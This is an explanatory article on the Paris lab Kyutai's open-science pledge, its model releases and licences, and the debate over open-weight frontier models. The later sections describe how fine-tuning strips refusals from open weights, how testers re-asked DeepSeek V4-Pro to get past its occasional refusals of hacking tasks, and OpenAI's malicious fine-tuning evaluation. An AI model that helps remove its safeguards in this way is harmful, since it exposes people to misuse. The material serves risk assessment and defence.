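# Kyutai's open-science policy and the debate over releasing AI models openly

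## What Kyutai promised to publish, and why

Kyutai is a non-profit laboratory in Paris that researches artificial intelligence and gives the results away. It is best known for its speech models, and it also works on text and video. Three backers launched it on 17 November 2023: Xavier Niel, founder of the French telecoms group iliad; Rodolphe Saadé, head of the shipping company CMA CGM; and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. They announced nearly €300 million in funding, and the laboratory promised to share the models, code and technical details of every project.

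People disagree about whether AI labs should promise to release their models openly. Anyone who downloads a model can study it, correct it and build on it without permission, including people who want to defraud or harm others. Kyutai is a useful case because it made its commitment in writing on its first day and has no investors expecting a return.

### The laboratory and its money

Kyutai (2023) introduced its six founding researchers in a press release that reads partly as a list of their earlier open-source work. Hervé Jégou had founded Faiss, a widely used library for searching very large collections of data, at Meta's research lab. Alexandre Défossez had led AudioCraft, Meta's open-source toolkit for generating sound and music, and Edouard Grave had co-led Meta's LLaMA language model. Laurent Mazaré, who had worked at Google DeepMind and in finance, wrote popular machine-learning libraries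 for the programming language Rust. Neil Zeghidour had run a team working on generated audio at Google DeepMind. Patrick Pérez, the chief executive, came from the car-parts maker Valeo. A scientific committee of three advised them: Yejin Choi of the University of Washington; Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta; and Bernhard Schölkopf of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen.

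iliad and CMA CGM each gave €100 million. Schmidt's share is less clear. The press release has no figure for it, and Berthelot and Patel (2023), in *Billionaires including Eric Schmidt plow $300 million into a non-profit*, called the amount undisclosed. A year later Filloux (2024), in *Kyutai, le commando français contre l'IA américaine*, wrote that Schmidt had put in a full third of €300 million. Pérez had already undercut that sum. At a hearing before Paris councillors in September 2024, which the city transcribed in Ville de Paris' *La recherche sur l'IA à Paris* (2024), he put the official total at nearly €300 million and added that the true one was lower. He also confirmed the two French gifts at €100 million each, so any shortfall must lie on Schmidt's side. Pérez ran the laboratory and had no obvious reason to understate its funds, which makes a sum below €100 million the likelier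 reading.

The money came as a single endowment. Pérez told the councillors that the donors had no plan to add to it, and that buying much more computing power would shorten the laboratory's life. Scaleway, iliad's cloud subsidiary, would supply Nvidia processors at cost, according to The Decoder's *French AI lab Kyutai secures $330 million*. A company that publishes its best model gives its rivals something it could have sold. Kyutai, funded by donors, had no products to protect when it began, although a commercial spin-off followed later.

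### What there is to publish

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function. Its behaviour depends on numbers called weights, sometimes hundreds of billions of them, which a computer adjusts during training until the function does its task well. A laboratory can publish the weights or keep them private, and it can decide separately whether to publish what went into making them.

A scientific paper, the most traditional thing to publish, lets outsiders follow the method, judge the experiments and try to build something similar, but it doesn't let them run the model. To do that, they need the weights and the inference code, the program that loads the weights and turns an input into an output. With both, they can run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't see what they do with it. They can also alter the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little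 further on their own examples.

But they cannot find out how the model came to be as it is. In its comparison of open weights with open-source AI, the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, pointed out that weights alone do not let an auditor replicate a model's development or find where a bias entered. Training code provides some of the missing information. It includes the programs that clean the data and train the model, so an outsider with enough computing power can repeat the procedure or change it. The training data provides most of the rest. Pérez told the Ville de Paris hearing that this data determines what an AI understands of the world, and that most of it comes from the internet, with a strong tilt towards English. Someone who can inspect the data can look for that tilt directly instead of guessing at it from the model's answers.

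"Open weights" means that anyone may download a model's weights, whether or not the training code and data come with them. Most people in the field mean this by "openness." France's data-protection authority, CNIL, observed in its *In-depth analysis open source practices in artificial intelligence* (2024) that the word generally refers to publishing the model and its weights, and only sometimes to the code.

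"Open-source AI" is a stricter term, and the Open Source Initiative published the first version of its definition on 28 October 2024, almost a year after Kyutai's launch. The definition requires the freedom to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025) explains that a developer must therefore provide the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

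Training data was the hard part. Some participants wanted every open-source model to come with all its training data, since nobody can fully reproduce a model without it. The Open Source Initiative replied in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* that such a rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. The law may allow a hospital to train a model on patient records but not to share them, and a text may be in the public domain in one country but under copyright in another. The definition therefore requires developers to share whatever data they legally can, explain where others can find or buy data that is publicly available or for sale, and describe the rest in detail.

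Even with that concession, the definition is hard to meet. When volunteers tested it on existing models, OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, passed. Llama 2, from Meta, and Mixtral, from the French company Mistral AI, failed because they lacked required components or came with incompatible legal terms. Anyone can obtain the weights of Llama 2 and Mixtral, and people routinely call both models open source.

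"Open science" describes a way of working in which researchers publish papers, code, models and methods so that others can check and extend the results. It is the loosest of the three terms and has no fixed list of requirements. A laboratory can practise it by publishing a thorough paper without releasing any weights. Releasing weights is not enough if the company explains so little that scientists learn almost nothing from them. Kyutai has used the term about itself from the start.

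### How far the promise went

Kyutai (2023) made its clearest commitment in its founding post: "For each project, we will share models, codes and technical details". It said it would share these with everyone working in or around AI, from researchers and engineers to entrepreneurs and decision-makers. The words "for each project" and "will" make this a firm promise, while the press release of the same day uses the softer word "ambition" for sharing.

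The researchers' launch-day plans, as reported by The Decoder, were to publish the training source code and documentation of the training process along with the models. This went further than a promise of "codes", which could mean inference code alone and so offer only slightly more than open weights. The table compares these commitments with the later definition of open-source AI.

| Element | What it lets an outsider do | Open-source AI definition (2024) | Kyutai at its launch (2023) |
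|---|---|---|---|
| Paper, technical details | Follow and judge the method | Not a required element | Promised |
| Weights | Run and adapt the model, given code to load them | Required | Promised |
| Inference code | Run the weights without writing new software | Required | Promised, as "codes" |
| Training code | Repeat or change the training | Required | Planned |
| Training data | Look for bias and, with the code, rebuild the model | Share what the law allows, describe the rest | No commitment beyond documenting the training |
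| Licence | Know which uses are lawful | Must permit any purpose | None named |

Kyutai's promise went further than open weights but fell short of open-source AI, mainly because of the data. By 2024 Pérez was asking media groups and France's national audiovisual institute, the INA, for recordings, and he noted that the institute is the custodian of its archive, not the owner. Kyutai could hardly have promised to republish such material, but it could have promised to describe its data, as the definition of open-source AI now requires. It later released tools for rebuilding the dataset behind one of its language models. The missing licence may matter more to an ordinary user, since a business can do little with downloadable weights if the terms forbid commercial use.

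Later statements clarified some of this. At the Ville de Paris hearing, Pérez defined open science as sharing programs, trained models and the know-how behind them, and he called free distribution of the laboratory's work non-negotiable. Niel and the laboratory's managers insisted to Filloux that Kyutai would file no patents and would place everything in the public domain, so anyone could build commercial products on the models. Taken literally, this is the most generous version of the promise. It is also the least exact, because no owner can set conditions on a work in the public domain, while software developers normally set some, even if only that users credit them.

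Kyutai's stated aim has since grown. In the founding texts, the aim was to build general-purpose models that are reliable, efficient and able to work with several kinds of input. On its website, Kyutai now says its mission is to "build and democratize artificial general intelligence through open science". Neither founding text uses the term artificial general intelligence, which usually means a system that can match people at most intellectual work. The wording on openness has become less definite. Kyutai now says it makes its research accessible to as many people as possible through publications, tutorials, demonstrations and open-sourcing, but the page does not repeat the pledge to share models and code for each project. This may only reflect the style of a home page. Kyutai has kept the open-science label. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *A Premier Franco-German Partnership for Open Science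 in Physical AI* (2026) announced that Kyutai co-founded a second non-profit open-science laboratory, KE:SAI, in May 2026 to work on AI that acts in the physical world.

### The reasons they gave

Niel's case was about Europe. French Tech Journal's *Xavier Niel's Plot To Win AI For France* quoted his keynote, in which he said he wanted "models which could be created in Europe" and wanted them to be open. In the press release he added that the whole European AI ecosystem would benefit. These aims fit together less neatly than he made it sound, because companies outside Europe can download an open model too. When Pérez asked media groups for data, they complained that China and the United States would also profit. He told the councillors he had replied that this is what open source means. Niel's position is stronger as an argument about dependence, because a European company with the weights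 on its own servers does not need an American supplier's permission to keep using them, even if others have copies.

Saadé said he wanted to put France and Europe at the forefront of AI research, give younger people the benefit of the technology and keep European businesses competitive. These are reasons to fund a laboratory in Paris, but they would support a secretive one almost as well. A spokesperson told Berthelot and Patel that Saadé's company, CMA CGM, also planned to use AI in its operations, human resources and customer relations. Both Saadé and Niel had invested in Mistral AI, so they stood to gain from a stronger French AI industry.

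In the press release, Pérez promised "open research available to everyone". At the Ville de Paris hearing ten months later, he said that competition among the American technology giants had led their laboratories to publish less and share less code, which some researchers found unacceptable. All six founders had worked in such laboratories. Openness was therefore a way to hire people as well as a principle, and The Decoder called the freedom to publish one of Kyutai's main arguments for attracting researchers. Filloux cited an estimate that senior scientists at Facebook earned well over a million dollars a year on average, and Kyutai, as a non-profit, could not offer shares to make up the difference.

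Pérez also told the councillors what he thought motivated the donors. He thought Schmidt had a geopolitical motive, believing that the whole field would be healthier if AI were present in Europe too. He said the two Frenchmen were strengthening an ecosystem in which they had other investments. He acknowledged that donors benefit from talking directly with the researchers, though they have no privileged access to the results, which everyone can read.

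Défossez gave the most scientific reason for publishing. Mistral AI had raised money in June 2023 and released its first model in September, while Kyutai hoped to have one within a year. He told the launch audience that Kyutai was not necessarily aiming to match Mistral's speed, because it wanted to provide understanding and "a code base to explain the results". Only this reason requires publishing training code, because explaining why a model behaves as it does depends on knowing how it was made. European independence requires only weights that European firms may use.

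Neither the founding press release nor the founding post mentions misuse. The research agenda in the press release covers reliability, interpretation and evaluation, which concern whether a model works well and whether people can understand it, but not how someone might misuse a model that works well. The Open Source Initiative later left safety limits out of its definition too, and called responsible development and use a separate conversation. But Kyutai had chosen voice as its first project, and the press release credits Zeghidour with earlier work on a translation system that preserves the speaker's own voice. Kyutai's pledge to share the models from each project made no exception for models that imitate people. By September 2024 Pérez was telling the councillors that impersonation was one of the risks of generative AI, though he did not connect it with what his laboratory should release.

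## What Kyutai has released, and on what terms

Kyutai's *Papers* lists 26 publications, and many of the abstracts end with a link to code or weights. But outsiders can do much more with some of these releases than with others. The table compares five projects from different years and lines of research.

| Project | Paper | Weights | Licence | Inference code | Training code | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
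| Moshi, spoken dialogue (September 2024) | Yes | Yes | Weights CC-BY; code MIT and Apache 2.0 | Yes | Fine-tuning only | Description only |
| Helium 1, language model (April 2025) | None; blog post | Yes | Data tools Apache 2.0; weights not confirmed | Not confirmed | Data preparation (dactory) | Public sources, plus tools to rebuild the dataset |
| Hibiki-Zero, speech translation (February 2026) | Yes | Yes | Weights CC BY-NC-SA 4.0; code MIT | Yes | None announced | Description, plus a 45-hour benchmark |
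| MIRA, game world model (July 2026) | Yes | None announced | Dataset CC BY-NC-SA 4.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes, after login |
| REKI, robot control (October 2026) | Yes | Yes | Not confirmed | Yes | Yes | Public datasets, plus code to prepare them |

MIT and Apache 2.0 are standard open-source licences for code, and both allow commercial use. The other two are Creative Commons licences. Under CC-BY, anyone may use a work for any purpose as long as they credit its maker. CC BY-NC-SA adds a ban on commercial use and requires anyone who shares an altered version to use the same licence.

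Moshi, Hibiki-Zero and REKI meet the founding pledge to share each project's models, code and technical details. Kyutai announced no weights for MIRA, so MIRA does not meet the pledge, although Kyutai released more of its training data than of Moshi's.

### What is missing from Moshi

Moshi is a voice assistant that can listen and speak at the same time. According to The Decoder's *Kyutai releases Moshi, an open source conversational AI assistant* (2024), Kyutai released a technical report, three versions of the streaming inference code, and the weights of Moshi and Mimi, the component that compresses sound into units a language model can process.

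In the project's FAQ, Kyutai at first promised "some training / fine-tuning code" without giving a date. A later edit, *Mention the moshi-finetune repo*, replaced the promise with a link to fine-tuning code. Pilchen, a contributor, noted in *Announcement_3* that anyone can use this code to train Moshi further on any set of dialogues.

Fine-tuning starts from the finished model, though, and Kyutai has not released the code for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model acquires most of its abilities. In May 2026 its list of code repositories included general tools for managing experiments and writing training loops, but nothing described as Moshi's pre-training code. So for Moshi, the laboratory's best-known model, the researchers have not carried out their launch-day plan to publish training source code.

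Kyutai hasn't published the audio corpus either. Its *Model Card for Moshi* describes 7 million hours of "readily available audio content", mostly English speech, followed by 2,000 hours of phone calls from an existing collection, 170 hours of conversation that Kyutai gathered itself, and 20,000 hours of synthetic dialogue. For the text data, it lists five Wikipedia dumps by year and ten snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, by number. It names no sources for the 7 million hours, so an outsider has no list to check for bias or for recordings used without permission. Copyright may well prevent Kyutai from releasing the recordings, but it doesn't prevent Kyutai from listing their sources.

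### Two models that outsiders can rebuild

For text, Kyutai avoided the copyright problem by releasing tools to rebuild its training data instead of republishing other people's writing. It released Helium 1, a language model with 2 billion weights, on 30 April 2025 and described it in Kyutai's *Blog* as "open-sourced for reproducibility". It also released dactory, a set of programs for rebuilding the training dataset. The dataset draws on Wikipedia, the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, open-access scientific articles and Common Crawl, according to the model card for Kyutai's *Hibiki-Zero*, which uses Helium 1 as its text model. These sources are all public, so anyone can fetch them and process them in the same way. The open-source AI definition allows much the same arrangement for data that a developer cannot legally redistribute.

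Marrie, Pacaud and colleagues (2026) went further with REKI, a model that works out a robot's next movements from camera images and a written instruction. They published all the weights and the code for every stage, from cleaning the data to running the model on a real robot. They trained the model on public robot recordings, first-person videos of people handling objects, and image-and-text data.

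Their reason was scientific, and similar to the one Défossez gave at the launch. The strongest robot models learn partly from private data, and each new model changes the design, data and training method at once, so nobody can trace an improvement to a single choice. With REKI, a researcher can change one part and train again. Pre-training used 32 Nvidia H100 processors, compared with 1,016 for Moshi's training, so a university group with decent funding could plausibly repeat the process. Openness doesn't seem to have reduced performance much. REKI scored highest on one of the three benchmarks the researchers emphasise, and only models about twice its size beat it on the other two.

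Kyutai's researchers built REKI on Qwen3.5-2B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which publishes Qwen's weights but not its training data. "Public data" therefore refers only to the robot training data, not to the data Alibaba used to train Qwen.

### Licences that forbid commercial use

Kyutai's *Hibiki-Zero* translates French, Spanish, Portuguese and German speech into spoken English while the speaker is still talking. In the paper's abstract, Kyutai announces the release of the model's weights, inference code and a benchmark for testing other translation systems. The code repository has instructions for running the model but not for training it. Kyutai describes the training speech, about 40,000 hours for each source language, but has not published it.

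Hibiki-Zero's weights are under CC BY-NC-SA, which bars commercial use, so a travel company cannot build the model into an app that it sells. The open-source AI definition requires freedom to use a system for any purpose, so Hibiki-Zero would not meet it even if Kyutai published all its training data. It is therefore an open-weights model rather than an open-source one. The inference code is open source under an MIT licence, but that is of little use to a business without the right to use the model it runs.

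The first Hibiki, which Kyutai released in February 2025 and which translates only from French, carries a CC-BY 4.0 licence on the page for Kyutai's *hibiki-1b-pytorch-bf16*. Within a year Kyutai had tightened its terms, and Hibiki-Zero carries a non-commercial licence. The owner of the rights can still sell companies permission for commercial use, so Hibiki-Zero has a commercial value to its owner that the first Hibiki largely lacks. That may be why Kyutai changed the terms, but there is no evidence that it has sold any such permission.

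Moshi's terms are looser but slightly confusing. Its weights are under CC-BY, which allows commercial use, but the developers wrote in the model card that it is "for research only". CC-BY contains no such condition, so the remark seems to be advice, though a cautious company might want to confirm that. None of these licences puts anything in the public domain, although Niel and the laboratory's managers had told Filloux that everything would go there.

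MIRA's restrictions have a different origin. MIRA is a world model, which means it predicts what will happen next in an environment. It generates video of a four-player match of the game Rocket League in response to the players' key presses. Kyutai built it with the company General Intuition, in collaboration with Epic Games, which holds rights in the game. The dataset, Kyutai's *Rocket Science*, is about 27 terabytes. Users must log in, share their contact details and accept terms before downloading it. The licence is non-commercial, and any commercial use of Rocket League content needs separate permission from Epic Games, a condition Kyutai could not have waived alone.

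The researchers trained MIRA on 10,000 hours of play. The published training set contains 1,792,926 clips of about four seconds each. That is roughly 2,000 hours of matches, or 8,000 hours if each of the four players' views is counted separately. Both figures are below 10,000, so Kyutai has probably published most of the data but not all.

Even so, the release was enough for an outside developer named Alakazam to train a smaller reproduction and publish the weights. Alakazam's *Model Card for MIRA Mini PSD* states that these weights inherit the dataset's non-commercial licence. Kyutai's terms for the data therefore also limit what other people can do with the models they train on it.

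### Is Kyutai the only fully open laboratory?

Asked in June 2026 how Kyutai measures its impact, Défossez replied that, to his knowledge, Kyutai was the only leading research laboratory that is entirely open (JDN, *Kyutai créera plusieurs world models selon les cas d'usage*, 2026).

Kyutai isn't entirely open, as Moshi and Hibiki-Zero show, and other groups also release models openly. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle publishes the weights, training code and training data of its OLMo language models, and OLMo had already passed the Open Source Initiative's test when Kyutai released Helium 1. In September 2025 the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a language model with open weights, training code and the means to reconstruct its data. In robotics, Marrie and colleagues at Kyutai wrote that OpenVLA, Octo and RDT-1B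 had released their full pipelines on public data, followed by SmolVLA and Ai2's MolmoAct.

Défossez might reply that the word "leading" excludes these. Neither Ai2 nor the Swiss group builds the world's most capable models, but Kyutai doesn't either, and the largest Apertus model has 70 billion weights, compared with 2 billion for Helium 1. Kyutai has a better case for calling itself a leader in real-time speech, but speech is also where it has withheld the most: Moshi's pre-training code and audio, the commercial rights to Hibiki-Zero, and part of its voice-cloning work.

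### Who has built on the models

Défossez's examples of reuse were stronger evidence. He told JDN that Nvidia had built its voice model PersonaPlex on Moshi, that Alibaba's Qwen team had adopted Kyutai's text-to-speech model, and that Mistral AI had adopted Kyutai's speech recognition model.

The Nvidia example has some indirect support. Kyutai's *moshika-rl-seamless* includes two models, one based on Moshi and the other on PersonaPlex, both with further training on turn-taking. This is consistent with a shared design but does not prove one, and the account is Kyutai's, not Nvidia's. For Qwen and Mistral, the evidence is Défossez's statement. The French verb he used, *reprendre*, is also ambiguous. It could mean that the companies reused Kyutai's weights or that they borrowed a published method and trained their own. A company needs a suitable licence to reuse the weights commercially, but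 it may need only the paper to borrow a method.

This reuse is a benefit of openness, though two of the three developers Défossez named are large American and Chinese companies, not the European companies Niel had in mind. Moshi's CC-BY licence allows this reuse, but under Hibiki-Zero's licence they would need Kyutai's permission to sell the result.

The laboratory's backers use its work too. CMA CGM and the newspaper La Provence have deployed Kyutai's speech synthesis to read articles aloud.

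### Gradium and Kyutai Transfer

In 2025 some of Kyutai's researchers started a company, Gradium. Kyutai calls it the laboratory's first spin-off and says it will turn "this open speech research into production-ready systems". Gradium raised €60 million with the help of Niel, Saadé and Schmidt, according to *Kyutai, le labo IA à but non lucratif* (Paquette, 2026). Kyutai's description does not commit Gradium to releasing its models, and Kyutai's own promise to publish does not bind a separate company. The donors now also own part of a business set up to develop Kyutai's findings commercially.

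Paquette reported in September 2026 that Kyutai had quietly opened a subsidiary, Kyutai Transfer, over the summer to earn money from its research. Under its statutes, the subsidiary can sell consulting, expertise, training and technical assistance, and it can create or invest in new ventures, as long as it respects the commitment to open science. Kyutai has reason to want the income because its donors had no plan to add to the original endowment.

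A spokesperson compared Transfer with the commercial arms of the Institut Curie, a French cancer research centre, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. She told Paquette that Kyutai publishes all its work, including work done in partnerships, as open source and open science, and would continue to do so. Paquette, whose outlet has Niel among its shareholders, objected to the comparison because billionaires had not founded either institution.

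He also asked whether Kyutai was following OpenAI, which began as a non-profit in 2015 and later added a commercial company to raise capital. Musset (2026) reported in *Kyutai, le laboratoire d'IA de Xavier Niel, se lance dans le commercial* that Kyutai rejects the parallel. Kyutai has the stronger case when it comes to what Transfer is set up to sell. OpenAI sells access to models that it keeps private, whereas a company can sell advice about a model that everyone can download, as many open-source firms do with software. Transfer's power to create and invest in ventures is more concerning, because a venture could keep its own models closed.

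The assurance about partnerships is also vaguer than it sounds. Kyutai announced no weights for MIRA, which was a partnership. The spokesperson did not name a licence, and a non-commercial one would still let Kyutai charge companies for the same model. Raby (2026) reported in *Free révèle travailler sur de nouvelles solutions avec Kyutai (Iliad)* that Free, iliad's telecoms operator, was developing new services with Kyutai and might announce them within weeks or months. If the assurance holds, Free's competitors will be able to download the models behind those services, and a licence like Moshi's would let them use the models in their own products.

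## The arguments for and against releasing strong models openly

The dispute over open release is mostly about frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Kyutai has never released one, but two people who helped start it disagree about how freely such models should be shared. Yann LeCun, who joined its scientific committee at the launch, campaigns for open models. Eric Schmidt, who helped fund Kyutai, has argued for keeping the most dangerous AI away from people who would misuse it.

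### The case for release

Scientists cannot properly test claims about a model they cannot examine. A researcher who has the weights can look at the model's internal calculations, change them and see what happens, while one using a company's website can only send questions and read answers. Researchers can rarely train a comparable model themselves, because leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities, says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that some of its own safety research requires open weights.

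But most open releases give science less than this argument suggests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the open-source definition requires. Research also doesn't strictly require that everyone have the weights. A developer could give full access to selected scientists, though it would then choose who examines its model and could leave out its critics.

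Supporters also say that outside scrutiny makes models safer. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Mistral AI and many other companies signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. They argued that a broad community finds and fixes more weaknesses than one company can, as happened with open-source software, and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'.

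The comparison with software is weak because flaws in a released model are harder to fix. When someone finds a bug in a program, the maintainer can usually correct the faulty lines and send out an update. A model's developer has no such lines to correct and cannot make people replace the copies they downloaded. Attackers can also study the weights, and may find attacks that also work against similar closed models.

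Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, declined to sign the letter. He wrote in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* that wide access seemed at least as likely to help attackers as defenders. His example was biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence against it would take years. The letter is more convincing about computer security, because a defender who finds a flaw in a program can often fix it within days.

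The argument about power has become stronger since Kyutai's launch. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models. Lambert and Xu feared that restrictions on open models might follow (*Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, 2026). At the VivaTech fair in Paris, LeCun compared the decision to banning the printing press (Kitson, *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*, 2026). Anthropic restored the models on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026), but the ban had shown the dependence on American suppliers that Niel had wanted Europe to escape through open models.

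Open weights do not spread power evenly, though. They come without the chips, data and staff needed to make the next model, so users depend on somebody continuing to publish. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, had open weights, and that Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. If those companies stopped publishing, their users would gradually fall behind, but they would keep the models they had, so the dependence is milder than if they could lose access overnight.

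Emmanuel Macron made the legal case for open release at Kyutai's launch, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. In a video message quoted by GPS Daily, he said the law should "regulate the uses, rather than the technologies themselves". Niel agreed and warned that regulation could slow European newcomers, according to The Decoder. This is reasonable, because the publisher of a general-purpose model can't foresee everything people will do with it, and fraud is already illegal whatever tool the fraudster uses.

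However, a law about uses works only if the authorities can find the user and if punishment afterwards is an adequate remedy. Someone who runs a downloaded model at home leaves no record with its developer, and punishing someone for starting an epidemic does not undo it. Macron's principle suits most uses of AI but fails for the rare ones that could kill very large numbers of people. The EU did not follow it fully, since the AI Act it adopted in 2024 also puts duties on the makers of general-purpose models, including open ones if they are capable enough.

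### The case for holding some models back

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), published in the autumn of Kyutai's launch, was the fullest early statement of the case against open release. It accepted that openness had brought large net benefits for most software and most AI, but argued that some models likely to arrive soon could pose risks that outweigh those benefits, and that developers should not release such models openly, at least at first. It also considered other ways to achieve the goals of openness, such as more limited forms of sharing.

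Their argument depends on models giving attackers real help. In 2023 this was largely a forecast, but there is now better evidence, at least for hacking. AISI built a simulated company network of about 20 machines and tested models on a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a leading closed model from November 2025. A long run cost about $46, compared with $85 for the closed model. The test shows that cheap, downloadable models can do part of an expert's work, but not that GLM-5.2 could break into a well-run company alone, because it tended to stall after about 11 steps and the network had no human defenders.

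The argument also depends on the assumption that safeguards will fail once people have the weights. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model on examples of compliance until it stops refusing. AISI's testers hardly needed to do this with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, which refused hacking tasks only occasionally. When it did, they asked again. People also get around the safeguards on closed models, but the company can watch for this, ban the user and fix the weakness.

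Finally, nobody can recall a model once its weights are released. Websites can delete a dangerous model, which puts off casual users, but a determined person will find another copy. Closed weights can get out too if somebody steals them, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of this as of December 2025. The permanence of an open release is part of what honest users want, since no provider can change or withdraw a model they rely on. But a developer cannot offer it to them without also offering it to criminals.

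If all this is right, developers should withhold models above some threshold of danger. Setting the threshold is difficult, and so is getting everyone to respect it, because one laboratory's restraint achieves little if another publishes an equally capable model a month later. Amodei proposes mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and admits that China would have to take part. He does not want a ban on open weights, though he acknowledged that Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, would gain from one. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported accusations that the company was using safety to protect its business. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to prefer AISI's measurements to the company's warnings, though the warnings could still be correct.

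A White House testing framework from August 2026 called for voluntary government tests before release only for closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). It exempted American open-weight models, though officials could include them later if their abilities jumped. The exemption makes sense only while open models remain well behind closed ones. Testing before release matters more for open models because, unlike closed ones, they can't be withdrawn if they turn out to be dangerous.

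### Marginal risk

Much of the disagreement comes from people making different comparisons. An opponent of release may point out that a model explains how to do something dangerous, and a supporter may reply that a search engine does too. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed that both sides estimate the marginal risk, which is a simple subtraction:

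marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

If criminals can already write convincing scam emails with existing tools, the risk of scams is high with or without an open model, so the model's marginal risk is small. A model that let an amateur make a weapon for the first time would have a large marginal risk, even if few people ever tried.

To estimate the risk without the release, evaluators have to find out what attackers can already do with search engines, ordinary software, older open models and closed models whose safeguards they have bypassed, and how often existing defences stop them. To estimate the risk with the release, they have to test the model as an attacker would use it, with the safeguards removed and extra training added, and then judge how well defenders could adapt. One good experiment would give two groups of similarly skilled people a harmless stand-in for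 the dangerous task, and give only one group the new model. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of the method set out by Kapoor and colleagues, which begins with naming a specific threat and ends with stating the uncertainties and assumptions.

In 2024, researchers found that existing research was not good enough to measure the marginal risk of open models. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026), most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with what is already available.

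Even a perfect measurement could mislead, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose a regulator allows any release that adds no more than two percentage points to an attacker's chance of success. Ten permitted releases could raise that chance from 5% to 25%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns about this kind of accumulation.

If a competitor will openly release an equally capable model in three months anyway, releasing now brings the harm forward by three months and adds little after that. Most of the responsibility therefore falls on the leading open developer, and laboratories that trail it can release with fewer qualms. The existence of an equally capable closed model is a weaker justification for release, because its developer can still monitor users and cut off their access.

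### Can developers make an open model harder to misuse?

One approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They filtered out documents related to biological threats and trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. To simulate an attack, they then trained the finished models on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text about biological threats, over as many as 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

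This result is the most encouraging technical news for supporters of open release, because the protection remains even when someone has the weights. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information given to them, for instance through a search tool. Filtering may also remove knowledge that a vaccine researcher needs.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, has tried something similar with a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed hacking-related material from the model's training but kept general coding skills, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). Filtering will probably work less well for hacking than for biology, because much of the skill hacking requires is ordinary programming skill.

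OpenAI took another approach before releasing the open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. It fine-tuned its own model for misuse to see how much harm the model could do in the worst case. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) calls this method malicious fine-tuning. For biology, OpenAI trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, it trained the model on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

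The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) compares the altered model with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with other open models. The altered model did worse than o3, which was itself below "High", the level at which OpenAI's rules call for extra safeguards. Compared with other open models, it might have added slightly to what people could do in biology, but on most of the biology tests another open model already scored at or near the same level.

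OpenAI was judging its own product, but its test was close to what Kapoor and colleagues had asked for, and few developers have done as much. The slight increase in biology is also the kind that is judged acceptable at each release but adds up over several. The result holds only for the attacks OpenAI tried. Someone may later find a way to get more capability out of the weights, which OpenAI cannot take back.

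### How far behind are open models?

Open models are about three months behind closed ones in general ability. Raschka (2026) found in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 177 days for the best American open model, Amazon Ergo. These figures count only models that the public can use, and companies may have had stronger ones in private.

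The gap is wider in hacking. In a joint British and American government test in July 2026, Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, scored 32.2% overall, while the top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability*). In October the research group Epoch AI put the best open model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). AISI's estimate in July was four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

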